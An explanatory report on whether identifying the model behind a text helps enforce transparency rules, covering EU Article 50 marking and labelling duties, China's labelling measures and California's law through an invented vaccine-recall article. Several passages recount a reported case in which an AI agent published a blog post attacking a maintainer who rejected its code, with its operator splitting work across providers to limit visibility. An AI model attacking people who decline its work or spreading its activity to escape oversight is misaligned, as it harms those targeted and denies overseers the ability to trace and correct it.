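# Can identifying the AI model that wrote a text support accountability under transparency rules?

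## The parties, the terms and what accountability requires

Large language models are computer programs that write text on request. People now use them for news, reviews, essays and technical documents, and readers often cannot tell the result from human writing. Several governments have responded with transparency rules that require companies to disclose that a text came from an AI system. The European Union's main provision is Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires companies that supply AI systems to mark the output in a form that software can read, and organisations that publish certain kinds of AI-written text to tell readers that AI wrote it.

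Model attribution, a separate line of research, means inferring from a text alone which model or family of models wrote it. It may help to enforce such rules. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) suggests that investigators of a harmful text could use attribution to trace the model or the company behind it. Whether that would let anyone hold a person or a company to account depends on what the rules require and who must comply.

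Two documents from 2026 set out how the EU rules are meant to work. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) (the Guidelines) define who has which obligations. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content (the Code) lists practical steps companies can take to comply. It is voluntary, as the Commission noted in its announcement of the final text, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026).

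### A doubtful article and the people around it

In an invented case, an unsigned 300-word article appears on a website that looks like a local newspaper's. The article is about a vaccine recall, but a reader who searches the health agency's site finds no mention of one. The page has no notice about AI. A few hours later, someone pastes the whole text into a post on a social platform, where far more people see it. The article is about 400 tokens long. Tokens are the units of text that language models process, and an English token averages three quarters of a word.

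If a machine wrote the article, the first party involved is the model developer, the company that trained the language model. The next is the provider, the company or body that puts an AI system, such as a chatbot or writing tool, on the market under its own name. One company can be both, but a small firm can also sell its own brand of writing tool that runs on another company's model, so identifying the model does not always identify the provider. Article 50 binds the provider of the system. A developer that only supplies a model for others to build on has no duty under that article, although the European Commission encourages such developers to build marking into the model.

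The deployer is the person or organisation that uses the AI system under its own authority, except for purely personal purposes. Authority here means deciding to use the system and how to use it, and does not require technical control over it. For example, the company that owns the news-like website is still the deployer if a freelancer uses a chatbot to produce articles on its behalf and under its control. The company is not the deployer if it only buys finished articles from an agency and has no say in whether the agency uses AI.

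The platform comes last in the chain. Under the AI Act, a platform that only passes on what others have made is neither a provider nor a deployer, and it has no duty to label the article. The Commission still asks platforms to preserve marks and labels, and other laws may require more of them.

Readers and regulators can demand an explanation from the companies. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for language models, treats both as forums to which the companies answer. In the EU, the regulator is usually a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the AI Act's product rules. It can act on its own initiative or on a complaint. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation may complain, including the reader who could not find the recall.

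### Four questions about one text

Someone who doubts the article may want to know whether the text is AI-generated, which model wrote it, who had it written, and who published it. Each question needs different evidence, and answering one can leave the others unanswered, though people tend to combine them in conversation ("Is this ChatGPT?").

Whether a text is AI-generated does not always have a yes-or-no answer, because a person may have drafted it and a machine rewritten half. Even if the answer is a firm yes, any model on the market could have written it. Identifying the model narrows the possibilities, though usually to a family and not to a particular product. In the scheme Ko and colleagues use, everything from GPT-3 to GPT-6 counts as one source. The party who had the text written is the person or organisation that typed the request or set up the software that did. The vaccine article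 also has at least two publishers, the website and the person who pasted it onto the platform, and that person may never have used an AI system.

A case from February 2026 shows how much the answers can differ. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the widely used Python charting library matplotlib, rejected a code contribution from an account called crabby-rathbun. The account appeared to belong to an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, running on the open-source OpenClaw software. Willison (2026) reported that week that the account replied with a link to a blog post attacking Shambaugh. Some days later, the agent's operator came forward anonymously. According to Shambaugh's own post on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the operator had switched between models from several providers, so that no single company could see everything the agent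 was doing. The operator also denied having ordered the attack or read it before it was published.

Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent had acted alone, 20% that the operator had directed or approved the post, and 5% that a human had written it or prompted it by hand while posing as an agent. These are his own estimates, and he was the target of the post. The post was very probably AI-generated, by one of several models. The person responsible for the agent was unnamed and may not have asked for this text. The agent was the publisher in the sense that its account put the post online. Naming the model would have led to a company that, if the operator's story is true, held only part of the record.

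### What accountability requires

Most writing on AI accountability starts from the political scientist Mark Bovens's 2007 definition of accountability as "a relationship between an actor and a forum". In the full definition, quoted in *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026), the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) gives a shorter version, in which the forum can request information, discuss it with the actor and impose a sanction. Chaturvedi and colleagues list five elements (actor, forum, standards, process and implications) and say that the relationship exists only when all five are present.

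Accountability under a disclosure rule requires a duty, an identifiable party who owes it, evidence of a breach, and a consequence. This list omits the forum, to which the party answers, because a regulator, a platform or the readership is always available to fill that role.

The duty to disclose comes first because the other requirements matter only if it exists. Transparency rules cover disclosure, and other laws deal with whether a text is true. An accurate article about a vaccine can therefore break a transparency rule if a machine wrote it and the publisher failed to give readers a required notice, while a false and harmful article may break no such rule, for instance if a person wrote all of it.

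A party is identifiable if a forum can reach it. The website's owner may qualify even though the article is unsigned, if the site's legal notice gives a company name and an address. The evidence needed to show a breach depends on the duty. To show that a provider failed to mark its output, an authority would need reason to believe that this provider's system produced the article and that the mark was missing from the start rather than lost in later editing. To show that a deployer failed to label the article, the authority needs to know that the text was AI-generated and that no exception applied, but it does not need the provider's name. The consequence can be a fine, which is the example in *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024), but a platform can also remove a post, and readers can stop trusting a site.

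The four questions about the text feed into these requirements unevenly.

| Question | Requirement it bears on | In the case of the vaccine article |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text AI-generated? | The duty, and evidence of a breach | If no AI system wrote or altered the text, nobody had to mark or label it |
| Which model wrote it? | The party that owed the marking, and evidence that a mark is missing | The answer points to a developer, and from there to one or more possible providers |
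| Who had it written? | The party that owed the label, and whether the duty applied to that party | A company using a chatbot for its website may owe a label; a private person acting for purely personal purposes does not |
| Who published it? | The party that answers to readers, and whether an exception removes the duty to label | An editor may have reviewed the article and taken responsibility for it |

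The consequence, which no row in the table provides, depends on the forum's powers and on whether the party has money, a reputation or an address within the forum's reach.

Disclosure and accountability therefore differ. Chaturvedi and colleagues describe transparency without accountability as "publication without consequence", and Nakao (2025), in *Accountability of Generative AI*, concludes that transparency can contribute to accountability but is not sufficient for it. There is also sometimes accountability without transparency. While reporting on the attack on Shambaugh, the news site Ars Technica printed quotations attributed to him that an AI tool had made up. In an earlier post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh cites this as an example of the system working: the site admitted the error, the reporter apologised, and readers left more than 1,300 comments telling the editors what they thought.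 There was a duty (journalists do not invent quotations), a named party, evidence and a consequence, and none of these depended on which model had produced the quotations.

Nguyen and colleagues are much more pessimistic about the agent that attacked Shambaugh. They argue that some arrangements of people, software and institutions contain nobody who can answer for what happens, so no effort within those arrangements can produce accountability. They drew up a list of 20 such conditions from 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, then checked OpenClaw against it and found 17 of them. One of the 17 was present in the Shambaugh case, where the only actor anyone could identify was the agent, which used a made-up human identity. The test covers one system and relies on three public sources. The claim also seems too strong for this case, because an operator existed all along and could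 have answered, but the forum didn't have the operator's name. On Nguyen and colleagues' own terms, a change to the arrangement, such as a platform rule tying every agent to a verified person, might have supplied it.

### Marking and labelling

The two disclosure duties are marking and labelling. In marking, the provider adds a machine-readable signal to its system's output. For text, this may be a watermark, a statistical pattern in word choice that readers cannot see but a matching detector can find. In labelling, the deployer or a platform adds a notice that readers can see without any tool, such as a line under the headline. The provider has to mark the vaccine article when the chatbot generates it, before anyone knows where it will end up. A label is required only once the text is published, and only if it falls under the rule. A recall notice can fall under it because the Commission's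 list of public-interest subjects includes public health.

A text can have either a mark or a label without the other. An article that an editor has reviewed and taken responsibility for may carry a watermark and lawfully have no label, and a scrupulous publisher may label an article whose mark has been lost. Copying also affects them differently. When somebody pastes the article into a post, the label under the headline is lost unless that person copies it too. Any metadata in the web page's file is also lost, because the pasted text is plain characters with no file to hold it. A watermark is in the words themselves, so it is copied with them and remains at least until someone rewrites enough of them.

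The Commission expects a detector to give a readable result on whether content is AI-generated or manipulated. The result does not have to show which model wrote the content, and the mark does not have to identify its maker. But as long as providers run their own detectors for their own marks, a positive result will still point to a company.

### How a model writes, and what can be traced

Watermarks and model attribution both exploit the way a language model produces text, which is one token at a time. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe the loop. The model takes the tokens so far, including the user's request, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it and starts again, until it draws a special end token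 or reaches a length limit. After "The agency has recalled two", a model might give "batches" a probability of 0.55, "lots" 0.30 and "shipments" 0.05, with the remainder spread over thousands of unlikely tokens. (The numbers are made up.) The probability of a whole text of n tokens, given the request, is the product of the steps:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

For the vaccine article, that means about 400 draws. A watermark alters the draws so that the chosen tokens form a pattern. Attribution leaves the draws unchanged and relies on different models assigning different probabilities to the same token. Ko and colleagues score a text token by token under a language model adapted to each family in turn, then pick the family whose model fits the text best. Both methods need more than one plausible token at each step. Where only one continuation makes sense, as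 in the second half of an agency's official name, a watermark can change almost nothing, and different models will presumably make the same prediction.

Diffusion language models start from a corrupted or masked sequence and fill in many positions at once, in any order, rather than writing from left to right. This causes problems for watermarks that depend on the preceding tokens. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models*, built a version that works for these models. Diffusion models are less mature than token-by-token models, though *Global Sketch-Based Watermarking for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes the gap as steadily narrowing.

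Attribution is easy to confuse with tracing a model's output to its training data, the documents from which the model learned. *Large Language Model Sourcing*, a survey by Pang, Gu and colleagues (2025), distinguishes both from tracing an output to documents that the model looked up while writing. The clearest example of tracing to training data is *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), a tool built for the OLMo models, whose training data is public. In about four and a half seconds, it finds the passages in a model's response that occur word for word in the 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) of the model's training set.

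Such a tool would be of little use for the vaccine article, because an investigator would already have to know the model and have all of its training data, which is a trade secret for many commercial models. The investigator could also conclude little from a match. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matching documents as the cause of the output or as evidence for it, and a stock phrase like "out of an abundance of caution" would presumably appear in many recall notices.

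Pang and colleagues also separate methods that plant a marker beforehand, such as watermarks, from methods that infer the source afterwards. Planted markers need the provider's cooperation, whereas inference works on any text but yields only probabilities. Pang and colleagues overstate the certainty of planted markers in text when they call attribution by this method deterministic. The watermark detector that Dathathri and colleagues describe compares a score with a threshold, so its result is also statistical.

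## Deciding whether EU law requires a text to be marked or labelled

Investigators should check whether the law required the vaccine article to carry a watermark before they run it through a watermark detector. Article 50(2) contains the provider's duty to mark, and Article 50(4) contains the deployer's duty to label. The duties have different conditions and exceptions, so the vaccine article can fall under both, one or neither.

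To apply the test to the invented case, suppose also that a company in the EU owns the website and earns money from advertising on it, that an employee got the article from a chatbot with a one-sentence prompt, and that the company put the result online on 3 December 2026.

### Dates, places and the standing of the texts

Both duties have applied since 2 August 2026, but providers whose generative systems were on the market before then had until 2 December 2026 to start marking, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, reported that this grace period ended that day. The extra time came from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which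 reproduces the official text.

The extra four months for older systems applied only to marking and detection, not to labelling. The Guidelines are exact about this, but the web page for the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* is loosely worded and could give the impression that the delay covered both duties.

The marking duty depends on when a text was generated, and the labelling duty on when it was published. Providers do not have to mark output from before 2 August 2026, but a publisher must label a text that a machine wrote in July if it goes online in August or later. Suppose the chatbot had been on the market since 2025 and had written the vaccine article in November. The provider would presumably not have had to mark it, but the company would still have had to consider a label when it published the article in December. An investigator who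 finds no watermark therefore has to ask when the text was generated, and the date on the web page shows only the latest possible date.

Being based outside the EU rarely exempts a provider or deployer from the rules. The provider is bound if people in the EU use its system's output, unless that use was incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised. The deployer is bound if it foresees that its output will reach the EU. The European Commission treats posting a deep fake on the open internet as enough to meet this condition, and the same reasoning would presumably apply to posting an article.

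Neither the Guidelines nor the Code is law, but the Code, drafted by six independent experts, has some official backing. According to Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), the Commission concluded on 8 July 2026 that the Code adequately covers the marking and labelling duties, and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, endorsed that opinion the next day.

A company that signs the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance, and authorities will focus on whether the company has kept its commitments. However, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, acknowledges that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that does not sign may comply in some other way, but the European Commission expects it to compare its own measures with those in the Code and warns of more requests for information.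 The Commission also notes that national authorities would assess those measures individually. The same watermark could therefore satisfy one authority and not another.

### Whether the provider had to mark the text

The chatbot's provider owed a mark if all of these conditions hold:

1. The product is an AI system, not just a model or another component.
2. The system generated the text or altered an existing one.
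3. The text is for people to read and is longer than a caption or a button label.
4. The system went beyond standard editing and minor changes.
5. No special exemption applies, such as those for criminal investigations and internal technical work.

The difference between a system and a model matters most when the model is open. The AI Act exempts many free and open-source AI systems, but not those covered by Article 50, so the provider of a free chatbot has the same marking duty as the provider of a paid one. A model released only as trained weights, with no application around it, is not a system, so the marking duty applies first to whoever builds a system from it.

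The European Commission also counts an organisation as a provider if it develops a system in-house and puts it into service for its own use under its own name. If the website's owner had downloaded an open model and written software to produce articles with it, the owner would probably be both provider and deployer. Identifying the model would then lead an investigator to a developer with no duty to mark or label the articles, when both duties fell on the website's owner. A provider may rely on the watermark that a bought-in model already adds, but it remains responsible for whether the output complies.

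The second condition is easy to meet, because a text that mixes human and AI writing counts.

The Commission excludes single words, image captions and interface labels from the marking duty because they are too short. It also excludes source code, including the comments that form part of it, and machine-to-machine messages that no person reads. A system that only selects or ranks existing articles produces nothing new to mark.

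Bontcheva and colleagues set a higher threshold in the Code than the Act does. They require no watermark in text shorter than 200 tokens, because they consider current techniques too unreliable below that length. The vaccine article, at about 400 tokens, exceeds this threshold, but a post of 100 words, or roughly 130 tokens, does not. Such a post is still long enough to fall under the Act, and as plain text it cannot carry metadata. A provider can therefore comply fully with the Code and leave many social media posts unmarked.

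Standard editing means preparing existing content for publication without creating anything new. Correcting grammar, polishing the style lightly and transcribing a conversation all qualify. The Commission also includes machine translation, even though it replaces every word. Summaries need a mark, and so do rewrites that change a text's style, structure and meaning. Many chatbots can do all of these things, so the duty depends on what the chatbot did to the text in question. If a person had written the false recall notice in Portuguese and the chatbot had translated it into English, the provider would not have had to mark it, although the English text might look no different from one the chatbot had made up.

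The exemption for internal business use is narrow. It applies only if the output is strictly technical, its audience is a limited and predefined group of professionals inside the provider's and deployer's organisations, and the company has safeguards to stop the output from leaving those organisations. An article on a public website does not qualify.

Some of these exclusions have a firmer basis than others. The Act itself lists exceptions for standard editing, for changes that do not substantially alter the input or its meaning, and for systems authorised by law to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. The exclusions for source code and internal business output come from the Commission, which derives them from the rule's purpose and from proportionality. They seem sensible, but a court could reject them.

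None of the exceptions applies to the provider in the vaccine case. The chatbot wrote a 400-token text from a one-sentence request, for people to read. If it did so after the relevant deadline, the provider had to mark the text and provide a way to detect the mark, since a mark that nobody can check does not satisfy Article 50(2). The Act requires solutions to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable only "as far as this is technically feasible", so a watermark that fails on one text is not automatically a breach. The authority would have to look at how the provider's method performs in general.

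### Whether the publisher had to label it

The duty to label has different conditions:

1. Somebody used an AI system in a professional capacity.
2. The system generated or altered the text.
3. The text was available to the public.
4. Its purpose was to inform the public on a matter of public interest.
5. Neither the editorial exception nor the one for criminal investigations applies.

The Act excludes people who use AI in a "purely personal, non-professional activity", and the activity must meet both conditions. According to the European Commission, an activity is professional if it brings a person regular economic benefit or belongs to a business, trade, occupation or freelance work. Advertising income therefore makes the website owner's activity professional. The employee who typed the request is not a separate deployer, because they acted under the company's instructions and control.

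This exclusion applies regardless of audience size. The Commission's examples of exempt use include a student's homework and deep fakes that individuals make in a personal capacity and spread on social media. By the same logic, a private person could have a chatbot invent a vaccine recall and post it where a million people read it, without having to label it. The chatbot's provider would still have to mark the text, and other laws might apply to the person. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers unpaid campaigners. Running a political page without earning anything from it is not obviously a professional activity, but it does not look purely personal either.

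The person who pasted the vaccine article into a post is not a deployer, because they never used an AI system to produce it.

Publication means that an indeterminate and fairly large number of unrelated people can read the text, whether or not they pay. Text on an open website or in a paywalled newspaper is published, but text in a small closed group on a messaging app or on a company's internal network is not. A news summary that a chatbot shows only to the user who asked for it also needs no label, even if thousands of users each receive a similar one.

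To inform the public, a text must be intended to communicate knowledge, opinions or facts. This excludes fantasy novels, but probably not hoaxes. A lawyer for the website might argue that a recall that never happened is not a fact, but that argument looks weak. The Commission lists reducing misinformation among the purposes of Article 50, and it would be perverse to exempt dishonest publishers from a labelling duty that applies to honest ones.

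The Commission interprets "matters of public interest" broadly. Its list includes public health, politics, public administration, justice, fundamental rights, security, the environment and consumer safety, as well as any economic, financial, political, scientific or cultural development that may be a relevant subject of public debate. Few news stories fall outside this list. The Commission's examples include a summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision, a lifestyle piece comparing diets for a particular disease, and a storm warning on a weather institute's social media profile. Advertisements and product descriptions are generally not covered, unless they make claims about subjects such as health, consumer safety or sustainability.

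A machine translation may need a label even though it needs no mark. The Commission treats translation as standard editing, which Article 50(2) exempts from marking, but Article 50(4), which covers labelling, has no such exception. The Commission also gives a human-reviewed machine translation as an example of text that the editorial exception exempts from labelling, which suggests that translations can otherwise require a label. A website that publishes unreviewed machine translations of health news may therefore have to label them, even though the translation tool's provider did not have to mark them.

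The vaccine article meets the first four conditions. A company used a chatbot in the course of business and published the result on an open website, and the subject was public health. Whether the company had to label the article depends on what happened between the chatbot's answer and publication.

### Human review and editorial responsibility

A publisher does not need to label a text if it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The exception requires both, so a company that accepts responsibility for a text nobody has examined does not qualify.

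The European Commission takes review to mean a deliberate examination of the text's substance, including at least a check of the facts, by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. Editorial control means that someone, such as an editor-in-chief, has the authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds and uses that authority in practice. It is not enough to check the spelling, give a quick approval, have a written policy that nobody applies, or use a second AI system to edit the work of the first. The exception no longer applies if the company has a chatbot rewrite a paragraph after an editor has approved the article.

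Editorial responsibility is ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, including the review. It can rest with an individual, an editorial board or the publishing company, so the lack of a byline on the vaccine article doesn't show whether anyone holds it. But the Commission expects the responsible person, function or company to be easy to find, with contact details, for instance in the site's legal information.

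The Code's rules for deployers have a drafting problem. They apply to text that both has had no human review or editorial control and has nobody holding editorial responsibility for it. Under the Act, the duty to label applies if either condition is met. A company that gives its name and address on the website but reviews nothing therefore has a duty to label under the Act but, on a literal reading, falls outside the Code's definition. The Act prevails because the Code does not replace it. The vaccine article could easily be such a case.

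A publisher that wants to rely on the exception needs limited documentation. Bontcheva and colleagues allow media companies that are already subject to editorial standards under media law to keep their existing procedures. Other signatories need a policy that gives the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility and describes the organisational measures and staff for review. They do not have to document the review of each text. These commitments apply only to companies that sign, and the rest have to demonstrate compliance by other adequate means.

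The drafters kept the record-keeping requirements light to protect media freedom and journalists' sources, and because logging every editorial decision would burden small publishers. But the light requirements make the exception hard to test for a single article. If the website's owner tells an authority that an editor checked the recall story, there may be no record that confirms or contradicts the claim. The authority would then have to rely on circumstantial evidence. A site with one editor and 300 new articles a day is unlikely to have examined the substance of each, and anyone who had checked this one would have found no recall on the health agency's site. Even so, a false article does not prove that nobody reviewed it, because editors make mistakes.

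Under the exception, an unlabelled text has at least three possible explanations: a person wrote it, a machine wrote it and an editor reviewed it, or the publisher broke the law. Identifying the model can help to rule out human authorship, but it cannot distinguish a reviewed text from an unlawful one, because the same chatbot may have written both and the texts may even be identical.

### What the mark and the label have to disclose

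Even if the provider and the publisher both complied, an investigator would learn little about where the article came from. According to the European Commission, the marking duty focuses on how content came into being and "not on who created the content". Providers need not record a full provenance chain, which is a history of where a text originated and what happened to it afterwards.

The Commission advises against processing information about the content's creator when marking or detecting content, because data protection law also applies. A provider that wrote each user's name into its watermark would go against this advice and might well break data protection law. Bontcheva and colleagues do, however, encourage signatories to record the name of the AI system, the provider's company name and the time of generation, and they also allow the model's identifier and version. The Code uses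 "encouraged" and "may" for voluntary measures, and "will" for measures that signatories must carry out.

| Information | Does the mark have to contain it? |
|---|---|
| That the text is AI-generated or manipulated | Yes |
| The AI system, its provider and the time of generation | No, but the Code encourages it |
| The model and its version | No, but the Code allows it |
| The full history of the text | No |
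| The person who had the text generated | No, and the Commission advises against processing this information |

The encouragement has little effect on an article like this one because the measure mainly concerns metadata, which text loses when it is pasted. A watermark could in principle carry the same information, but the Code does not require that.

The visible label contains even less information about the source, because no rule requires it to name the chatbot, the model or the provider. Article 50(5) requires the information to be clear and distinguishable, and to reach readers by their first exposure to the text. Under the Code, the label must show "AI" in capitals and can go above the text, near the headline or in a colophon at the beginning. The drafters encourage publishers to add whether AI generated or modified the text. A notice in the terms of use does not count as a label, and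 neither does the provider's machine-readable mark, because readers cannot see it.

Under the Commission's reading of the editorial exception, a publisher that leaves the label off a reviewed article should make a responsible person or company known to the public, but Article 50 does not require this of a publisher that labels the article. Readers of a labelled article may therefore learn that AI was involved without learning whom to complain to. Other laws, such as those that require a legal notice on commercial websites, may give them that information. The part of these rules that comes closest to naming someone accountable for a text concerns the publisher and does not depend on which model wrote it.

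Article 50(1) separately requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission adds that AI agents must also disclose the person on whose behalf they are acting, and gives accountability for the consequences of the agents' actions as a reason. This is close to the opposite of its position on marking, which is that information about the person behind a text should stay out of the process.

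If this rule had applied in February 2026, it would have been relevant to the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh. The Commission mentions coding agents as an example, and an open-source licence would not have exempted the provider of a finished agent. An agent that followed the rule would have told Shambaugh whom it was working for, which nobody could establish at the time. But the rule governs how the provider designs the agent, so an operator who can change the software or enter a false name may defeat it. The requirement to name the operator also comes from the Guidelines, while the Act itself requires telling people that they are interacting with an AI system. A provider whose agent was built to disclose only that it was an AI could argue in court that it had complied with the law.

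The rule on agents does not cover the vaccine article, because a company, not an agent, published it, and the Commission does not count that as direct interaction. Even if an agent had written and posted the article without help, this would probably not count either, because readers cannot reply to a static page. If the agent had also replied to comments under the article, it should have told each person it answered that it was an AI and whom it was acting for.

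## What China, California and other jurisdictions require of AI-written text

If the vaccine article had appeared in China, the chatbot's provider would have had to show a visible label with it and put its name or code in any file it supplied containing the text. South Korea also requires a label but lets the provider choose its form. In California, nobody would have had to disclose anything about the article, because the state's AI Transparency Act covers only images, video and audio. India's rules also leave out text. The table compares these four regimes with Article 50 of the EU's AI Act.

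| | China | California | South Korea | India | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law cover text? | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Must readers see a label? | Yes, but a provider may leave it out at a user's request | Not on text | The chatbot's user gets a label or a notice; later readers may get neither | Not on text | On some texts about matters of public interest |
| Must a hidden mark name the provider or system? | Yes, in file metadata | Not in text; in other media it must name both | No | Not in text | No |
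| Must anyone keep records? | The provider, for at least six months, if it left out the visible label at a user's request | No | Not under the labelling rule | Not under the rules on synthetic content | Not under Article 50 |
| What must platforms do? | Check file metadata and label content as AI-generated, possibly so or suspected | From 1 January 2027, show and preserve standardised data about a file's origin | Nothing under the labelling rule | Nothing for plain text under the rules on synthetic content | Nothing under the AI Act |

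### China's visible and hidden labels

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and three other government bodies issued the labelling Measures in March 2025. AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) is an unofficial English translation of all 14 articles. The Measures took effect on 1 September 2025, as did a technical standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity technology—Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025). According to Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, which includes a full translation of the standard, the standard is mandatory and so has almost the authority of a law.

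The provider has to add a visible label if its service could confuse or mislead the public. The standard's examples include chatbots and writing tools that imitate a person, so the tool behind the vaccine article would qualify. The label can be a phrase that mentions both AI and generation or synthesis, such as "AI generated", or just a superscript "AI". It can go at the beginning, middle or end of the text. The Measures also accept a conspicuous notice beside the text or elsewhere on the chatbot's screen. People who copy an answer will often copy a label in its last line too, but they won't pick up one that sits at the bottom of the chat window.

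Under a stricter rule for files, a service that lets users download or export a text must include the visible label in the file itself.

The hidden label also belongs in the file. Geopolitechs' translation describes a metadata field called "AIGC" with these main entries:

- a code for whether the content is, may be or is suspected to be AI-generated
- the name or code of the provider
- a unique number that the provider gives to the content
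- the name or code of the platform that distributes it
- a unique number that the platform gives to it

A provider may add a watermark as well, and the Measures encourage this, but neither document requires one.

China requires the provider to be named partly so that content can be traced. In a statement on zgm.cn, the Cyberspace Administration says labels serve to alert people and to help the authorities supervise content and trace its source. The European Commission, by contrast, does not want marking to identify a text's creator. The Chinese metadata has no field for the user's name either, and the content number could lead to a user only if the provider had kept a record of who received that output.

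The metadata has weaknesses as evidence. The standard reserves an entry where a provider can store security information to protect the label's integrity, but using it is optional. Without this protection, anyone who can edit a file's metadata could presumably replace one company's name with another's. The Measures prohibit maliciously deleting, altering, fabricating or concealing labels, as well as tools for doing so. This deters some people but does not help an investigator recognise a forgery. A file may also contain only one such label, with room for one provider and one platform. If one chatbot drafted an article and another rewrote it, the metadata would presumably name only one of the two companies.

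The standard defines a provider as an organisation or individual that offers generation services to the public, including through a programming interface. A company that downloaded an open model and ran it only to write its own articles therefore seems to fall outside the definition, although it would probably be a provider in the EU.

### Unlabelled text and the six-month log

A Chinese provider may supply text without the visible label if the user asks for it. The provider must first make clear in its service agreement that the user is responsible for labelling and for how the text is used, and then keep the relevant logs for at least six months. The exemption covers only the visible label, so if the user downloads the text as a file, the metadata must still name the provider.

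If the company behind the vaccine article had obtained an unlabelled text in this way on 3 December 2026, the provider would have had to keep the logs until at least early June 2027. The Measures do not specify what the logs must contain. Logs that held the whole output would be much more useful to an investigator than logs that held only an account number and a time.

The log rule also does not cover users who copy an answer without the label displayed beside it. They never need to request an unlabelled version, so the rule does not require the provider to keep a log. The users who do openly request one are probably not the ones an investigator is most likely to be looking for.

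Anyone who wants to consult the logs must also know which provider has them. An intact file's metadata identifies the provider, but AGORA's translation contains nothing that would help identify it from pasted text. Inferring the model could be useful in that case because it would shorten the list of companies to ask, though not necessarily to one.

### What Chinese platforms and their users must do

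Platforms in China have to label AI-generated posts themselves, and the wording depends on the evidence:

| What the platform has | What the platform must tell readers |
|---|---|
| File metadata that identifies the content as AI-generated | The content is AI-generated |
| No such metadata, but the user declares that the content is AI-generated | The content may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI generation | The content is suspected of being AI-generated |

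In each case the platform must also add its own name or code and a content number to the file's metadata. It must give users a way to declare AI content and remind them to do so.

Only the first row involves an active check, because the Measures require platforms to verify whether metadata contains a hidden label. The third row applies when a platform detects traces, and the translation does not clearly require platforms to look for them. A platform that runs no detector for AI-written text could argue that it never detected any traces. If it does run one and the detector flags a post, the platform has to warn readers based on a suspicion that may be wrong.

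The person who pasted the vaccine article into a post does not have to label it in the EU. Under the Chinese Measures, that person would have had to declare the text as AI-generated, because the duty falls on users who publish such content through an online service, even if someone else generated it. The Measures do not address people who share a text without knowing that a machine wrote it, and penalising them would be harsh.

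It is less clear whether the website's owner would have had the same duty, because a company that publishes on its own site is not obviously a user of somebody else's service and might count as the service itself. Either way, the ban on malicious deletion would apply if the owner had deliberately cut "AI generated" from the end of the article to hide its origin. The Measures have no exception for text that an editor has reviewed or for private individuals.

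### California's exclusion of text

California enacted its AI Transparency Act in 2024 as SB 942 and extended it in 2025 through AB 853. AI providers' duties began on 2 August 2026, the same day as those in Article 50. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains SB 1000, which rewrote those duties and took effect when the governor signed it on 30 September. The Act had applied only to systems with more than one million monthly users. It now applies to any generative AI system that the public can access in California, with some exceptions, such as a temporary one for assistive technology.

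SB 1000 did not extend the Act to text. The current wording, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, includes systems that produce text in its definition of a generative AI system, but applies the disclosure duties only to image, video and audio content. The maker of a text-only chatbot is therefore a "covered provider" but does not have to mark the chatbot's output.

California's legislature had considered covering text. An earlier draft of the 2024 bill, in LegiScan's *CA SB942*, would have required each provider to create a tool that told people how much of a text its system had written. LexBlog points out that legislators later removed the word "text" from the operative provisions. Under the earlier draft, the reader who doubted the vaccine article could have submitted it to each provider's tool in turn, but each provider would have needed a watermark or stored outputs to answer reliably.

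For the media it does cover, California requires more information about the source than China does. The hidden disclosure must convey, as far as technically feasible:

- the provider's name
- the name and version of the AI system
- the time and date of creation or alteration
- a unique identifier
- whether the system created the content or altered it

Providers can put the information in the file or on a permanent web page that the file links to. They must also offer a free tool that reads these disclosures. The tool may not reveal personal information found in the content unless the person concerned has expressly agreed, so it would normally identify the company and not the customer. Providers also had to offer users the option of a visible label until September, when SB 1000 abolished that requirement.

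The Act also covers companies that build on someone else's system. If a provider knows that a licensee has modified its system so that it no longer complies, the provider has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee. A notified licensee has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and to report back. If the licensee does neither, the provider must tell the state's Attorney General. For images, this lets the regulator learn from the developer which company altered the product. The same problem arises when a company builds a writing tool on another company's text model, but the Act gives the regulator no similar way to identify that company.

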